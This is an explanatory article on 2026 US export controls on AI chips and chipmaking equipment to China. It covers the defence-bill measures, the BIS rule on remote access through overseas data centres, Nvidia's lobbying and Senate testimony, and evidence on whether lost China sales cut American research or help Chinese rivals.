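Congress took up export controls again in July 2026, when lawmakers put three measures into the next defence bill. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

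Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The bill also deals with Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. A second measure, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips.

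In 2024, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research argued that Washington should not restrict them while their foreign rivals could still sell. The MATCH Act, which concerns equipment, addresses that complaint. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and would restrict sales and servicing by ASML and Tokyo Electron. This may not be what the American companies had hoped for, since they would compete on more equal terms but for a smaller market.

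Negotiators softened the servicing provision. An earlier version would have banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, but the new version would allow it with American permission. This is a significant concession to ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, because factories need regular maintenance to keep such machines running.

Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were lobbying the administration in September to remove or weaken the chip provisions. The report deserves some caution because it comes from a small AI news site, but Nvidia had successfully done the same a year earlier.

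It had less success this time. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, Faisal writes. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

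### The rule on overseas data centres

The administration had also begun to tighten its own rules. BIS issued guidance in May 2026 on Chinese-owned firms abroad, and in November it targeted a gap Hayashi had written about in July 2023, which let Chinese companies remotely use chips they could not buy.

This was the second attempt to limit China's remote access to AI chips. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that would also have restricted Chinese access through cloud services. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, attacked it as a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". The Trump administration rescinded the rule, including its proposed limits on remote access.

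The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 2023 plan was aimed at American cloud providers, but this rule controls the chips inside the data centre, so it can also apply to foreign operators.

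BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Qualifying American companies operating in those countries are exempt, though the seller must report the transactions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally writes export controls itself, and it did not explain why it hadn't written this one.

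Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Under pressure from Trump, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

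On 29 November Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, told CNN that controls would be "tightened up" if reports that some of the most advanced chips had reached China were confirmed. He also promised more rigorous procedures for sales of the next generation, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). The administration would presumably decide for itself what counted as confirmation, so he committed it to little.

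Four days later Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that he and Nvidia had long denied this. The denial had been part of the company's lobbying. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling in March 2025. He told The Wire China that Nvidia asked within an hour to meet him and told him there was no evidence of diversion.

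Huang told the senators that Nvidia had complied with the controls but could not see who ended up with its chips after computer makers built them into servers and sold them. That week, the company had said it would require foreign businesses that rent out its chips to use its tracking software. Huang still argued that American companies should be free to sell older generations of their technology abroad if the government permits it. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

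A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. A White House spokesman said the administration had been "very consistent" in keeping the most advanced chips from Chinese shell companies and would continue to act to protect American technology. The committee wants to hear from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department issues the licences. It has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

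## Do lost China sales mean less research?

Huang was defending a source of income when he told senators that American companies should be free to sell older chips abroad. The industry argues that this income matters to the country as well as to shareholders, because revenue from China pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead of foreign ones. In its view, if Washington blocks a sale, the Chinese customer will probably buy from somebody else, and the money will pay for a rival's research instead.

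The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes broad controls, often argues this. ITIF's *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026) adds that forcing American companies out would help Chinese firms grow larger.

Chip companies need to sell in volume because they spend so much before the first sale. American chip companies spent nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022, according to *Collateral Damage*, a 2024 CSIS memo by Kirti Gupta and two colleagues. A company that sells fewer chips has to recover its upfront costs from fewer sales, so it either raises its prices or earns less. In the memo's worst case, lower revenue leads to less research, which leads to weaker products and even lower revenue. Gupta and her colleagues call this a "death spiral", the phrase California Democrats used when they defended the equipment makers.

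The argument combines three claims: American firms lose sales, they do less research as a result, and Chinese rivals gain. Some of these could be true and others false, because a company can lose sales without cutting research, and a Chinese rival can grow whether or not an American company shrinks.

### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has revenue of 100, including 20 from China, and spends a fifth of its revenue, or 20, on research. If a new export control halves its Chinese sales, its revenue drops to 90. If it still spends a fifth of revenue on research, its research budget falls from 20 to 18.

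Now suppose other customers buy the unsold chips at the same price. Revenue goes back to 100 and research to 20. If they buy only half, revenue is 95 and research is 19. The effect on research depends largely on whether anybody else wants the chips. Nvidia lost billions of dollars on H20s it could no longer sell in China, though it could still use future factory capacity to make something else.

The firm might also keep its research budget at 20, which would be just over 22 per cent of its revenue of 90. It would find the money by accepting lower profits, paying shareholders less or cutting other costs. The shortfall would be smaller than the 10 in lost sales, because the firm would no longer have to make those chips. If they would have cost 4 to make, the firm is worse off by 6. A very profitable company can absorb that easily, but one that barely breaks even may have to cut research.

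### ITIF's estimate

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) applies the fixed-ratio version of this calculation to the whole American chip industry. It starts from 2024, when American chip companies earned about $318 billion worldwide, including $77 billion in China, and spent 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research. It then estimates the first-year effects of losing all, half, a quarter or a tenth of their Chinese revenue. The one-tenth scenario represents putting particular Chinese companies on the Entity List.

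| Chinese revenue lost | Sales lost | Research spending afterwards (from $56.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All | $76.7 billion | $42.7 billion |
| Half | $38.4 billion | $49.5 billion |
| A quarter | $19.2 billion | $52.9 billion |
| A tenth | $7.7 billion | $54.9 billion |

Losing the Chinese market completely would cut research by about 24 per cent and eliminate more than 80,000 industry jobs. Long calls that case hypothetical and acknowledges that the United States has imposed only limited controls. Research falls by roughly 2 to 6 per cent in the two cases with the smallest losses, which look closer to actual policy.

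Even these figures depend on assumptions that make the damage larger. In the model, foreign companies pick up every lost sale, and American companies sell none of those chips to other buyers and cut research in proportion to revenue. Long considers this fixed ratio cautious because she expects companies to spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. But a company that feared falling behind might well spend a larger share.

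Most of the market figures in the model come from the SIA, the industry's lobbying group. ITIF calls itself independent and nonpartisan in the report but does not name its funders there, so readers can't tell whether chip companies help pay for its work.

### Do American companies lose sales?

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had added to the Entity List or similar lists. Revenue, profitability and employment fell at these suppliers relative to firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared that those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find new customers at home or in allied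 countries to make up for the loss.

When BIS announced a listing, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain. In total, this took $130 billion off the companies' value. Gupta and her colleagues link that sum to the October 2022 rules, but it covers listings from 2010 to 2022, and some of the suppliers were outside the chip industry.

By contrast, the combined revenue of the big equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The 2024 figure is partly an estimate. The United States tightened its controls several times in that period. Gregory Allen, the researcher at the centre of the 2023 dispute over Nvidia's contacts with think tanks, did the analysis using the China revenue that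 the companies report to investors.

Allen thinks the most likely reason is that Chinese chipmakers stockpiled machines because they expected Washington to tighten the controls again. Many of those machines were probably still uninstalled in 2024. If he is right, the threat of controls brought forward sales that would otherwise have come in later years. A fall after 2024 would then be partly due to those early orders, so it would be a poor measure of what the newest rules cost.

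He also argues that some demand moved to other countries. If a Chinese factory cannot make an advanced chip, a factory in Taiwan or the United States will buy the machines and make it instead. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that his company forecasts sales from worldwide demand for silicon wafers and that the country "doesn't matter".

This can be consistent with the New York Fed's finding that suppliers did not replace their lost customers, because Crosignani and colleagues counted business relationships. If TSMC bought more machines from a company that already supplied it, the supplier would earn more without gaining a customer.

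Export statistics make the equipment makers' losses look worse than they were. The United States exported $6.4 billion worth of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 but only $5.9 billion worth the next year, according to figures from the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator that CSIS cites. But the companies were increasingly supplying China from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. By 2024 the three companies' equipment sales to China were 3.1 times the value of all American exports of chipmaking equipment to China, up from 1.6 times in 2021. Some of the loss therefore probably fell on American factory workers rather than on the companies' revenue.

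Nvidia's sales in China grew under the controls and then shrank. The revenue figures below come from its annual filing, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. The research figures come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2024 is mostly calendar 2023.

| Fiscal year | China revenue | Total revenue | China's share | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
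|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion | 10% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's China revenue doubled in fiscal 2025, while it was selling the H20, and fell by about a fifth the next year, when the US government required a licence for that chip. In the quarter to October 2026, its $2.4 billion of sales there made up only about 2 per cent of revenue.

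The table begins after the October 2022 rules, so it contains no year without controls. Nvidia's published figures for earlier years are not strictly comparable because the company changed how it assigns revenue. In fiscal 2026, it began assigning revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered instead of where it ships the goods, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

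### Does research fall?

There is little sign so far that lost China sales have reduced research. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher examined 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries, using managers' comments on investor calls to decide which ones the controls had affected. Research spending rose by 68 per cent at the affected companies and by 27 per cent at the others between the two years before the October 2022 rules and the two years after.

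The October 2022 rules were aimed at AI, so the companies they affected were also the ones that benefited most from the AI boom. Because of this overlap, which Schumacher himself offers as a possible explanation, we can't conclude that export controls are good for research.

His comparison for 2019, when BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, is less dramatic but probably more informative, because the AI boom had not yet begun. Research spending rose by about 30 per cent both at companies affected by the listing and at unaffected ones. Schumacher also found no case of managers telling investors that the controls had reduced innovation. This is weaker evidence, because managers usually want to reassure investors, just as they have reason to alarm officials.

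Rapid growth can hide a loss in research spending. Suppose the imaginary firm's revenue triples to 300 during a boom, but would have reached 320 if it could have sold freely to China. If it spends a fifth of its revenue on research, it spends 60 instead of 64. Its accounts show that research spending tripled, but not that it could have been 4 higher without the controls. To measure any such loss at Nvidia, we would need a similar company that had the same boom without the controls, and no company is quite like Nvidia.

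ITIF's model uses a fixed ratio, in which American companies cut nearly 18 cents of research for each dollar of sales they lose. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, Nvidia's revenue rose by $155 billion and its research spending by less than $10 billion, or about six cents for each extra dollar. If Nvidia cut research at the rate it had added it, the $5.4 billion fall in its China revenue in fiscal 2026 would have reduced its research spending by about $340 million, less than 2 per cent of its research budget. This rough calculation suggests that an industry average is a poor guide to the company with the most at stake in AI chips.

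The same pattern continued into 2026. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research in the quarter to April, 58 per cent more than a year earlier, while revenue rose by 85 per cent. In the quarter to October, its revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is about 50 per cent more than it spent on research in all of fiscal 2026, so a shortage of cash is hardly what limits its research now.

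Other companies have less to spare, and the damage could take longer to appear. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell warn in CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* that lost market share "could well undermine the competitiveness of U.S. firms" over time. They point out that Chinese companies are redesigning their products to avoid American chips, and a supplier dropped from a design may not get back in when the rules change. They also expected some American equipment companies to lose significant revenue, putting research at risk. Allen's totals for the three largest do not show such losses, but smaller suppliers may have had them.

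They warn that research would shrink but don't estimate by how much, so a few good years for Nvidia cannot refute the warning. The New York Fed's study gives it some indirect support, since profits pay for research and the affected suppliers became less profitable. But those suppliers did not significantly cut their capital spending, which suggests they did not give up on long-term projects.

If research is the main worry, the government can also pay for it directly. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues for combining targeted controls with sustained investment in American innovation. He thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

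### Do Chinese rivals gain?

Han, Jiang and Mei (*Management Science*, 2024) found that US sanctions hurt the Chinese companies they targeted and those companies' customers, but that Chinese companies supplying the targets became more productive and more innovative. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) likewise found that companies on the Entity List lost revenue, employees and assets.

The listed business is usually a customer of American chip companies, and their rival is the Chinese supplier that replaces them. So Huawei can suffer from losing American chips while a Chinese chip designer benefits from Huawei's orders. Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and bought more from suppliers in other countries.

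The most detailed evidence on research comes from an older control. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses, after dropping some products from a longer proposed list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Relative to the comparison group, the companies that lost access increased their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the technologies concerned.

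This is the strongest support here for the industry's claim, but patents are not the same as competitive products. Advanced chips are also much harder to copy than most of what BIS restricted in 2007. BIS had kept the products with the most direct military use on its list, so Beijing may have had its own reasons to support research on them.

Chinese toolmakers' accounts make the effect of the recent controls look less clear. Allen collected data on research spending from eight of them and found that it grew very rapidly both before and after the United States restricted equipment sales, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. The controls may have slowed the toolmakers by cutting off American parts and expertise, or their customers may have been spending the money on stockpiles of foreign machines. In 2023 Chinese companies still supplied only about 10 to 15 per cent of the chipmaking equipment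 that factories in China bought, nearly all of it for older kinds of chips.

Even in ITIF's own model, Chinese companies would gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion in sales that American companies would lose if they were shut out of China entirely. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion. Long divided the sales according to each country's existing market share, so the model leaves out Beijing's efforts to make customers buy from Chinese companies and may well underestimate China's gain.

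The US-China Business Council surveyed members with export licence applications stuck at the Commerce Department, and 82 per cent said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The survey covered several industries, and the respondents wanted their licences approved.

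The argument continued in November 2026. Castro (2026) warned in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, written for ITIF, that sweeping new restrictions could further weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips to China would hold back China's own chip industry. She said Chinese companies had obtained leading technology and copied it.

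Beijing wanted to replace foreign suppliers long before the recent controls. In 2015 it set targets for how much chipmaking equipment should be Chinese, and it has subsidised toolmakers for more than a decade. American controls made the effort more urgent. Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large Chinese memory maker, started removing American companies from its supply chain in 2019, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full-time. No significant American control applied to the company then, but it feared future ones. A licence that Washington can withdraw is unlikely to remove that fear.
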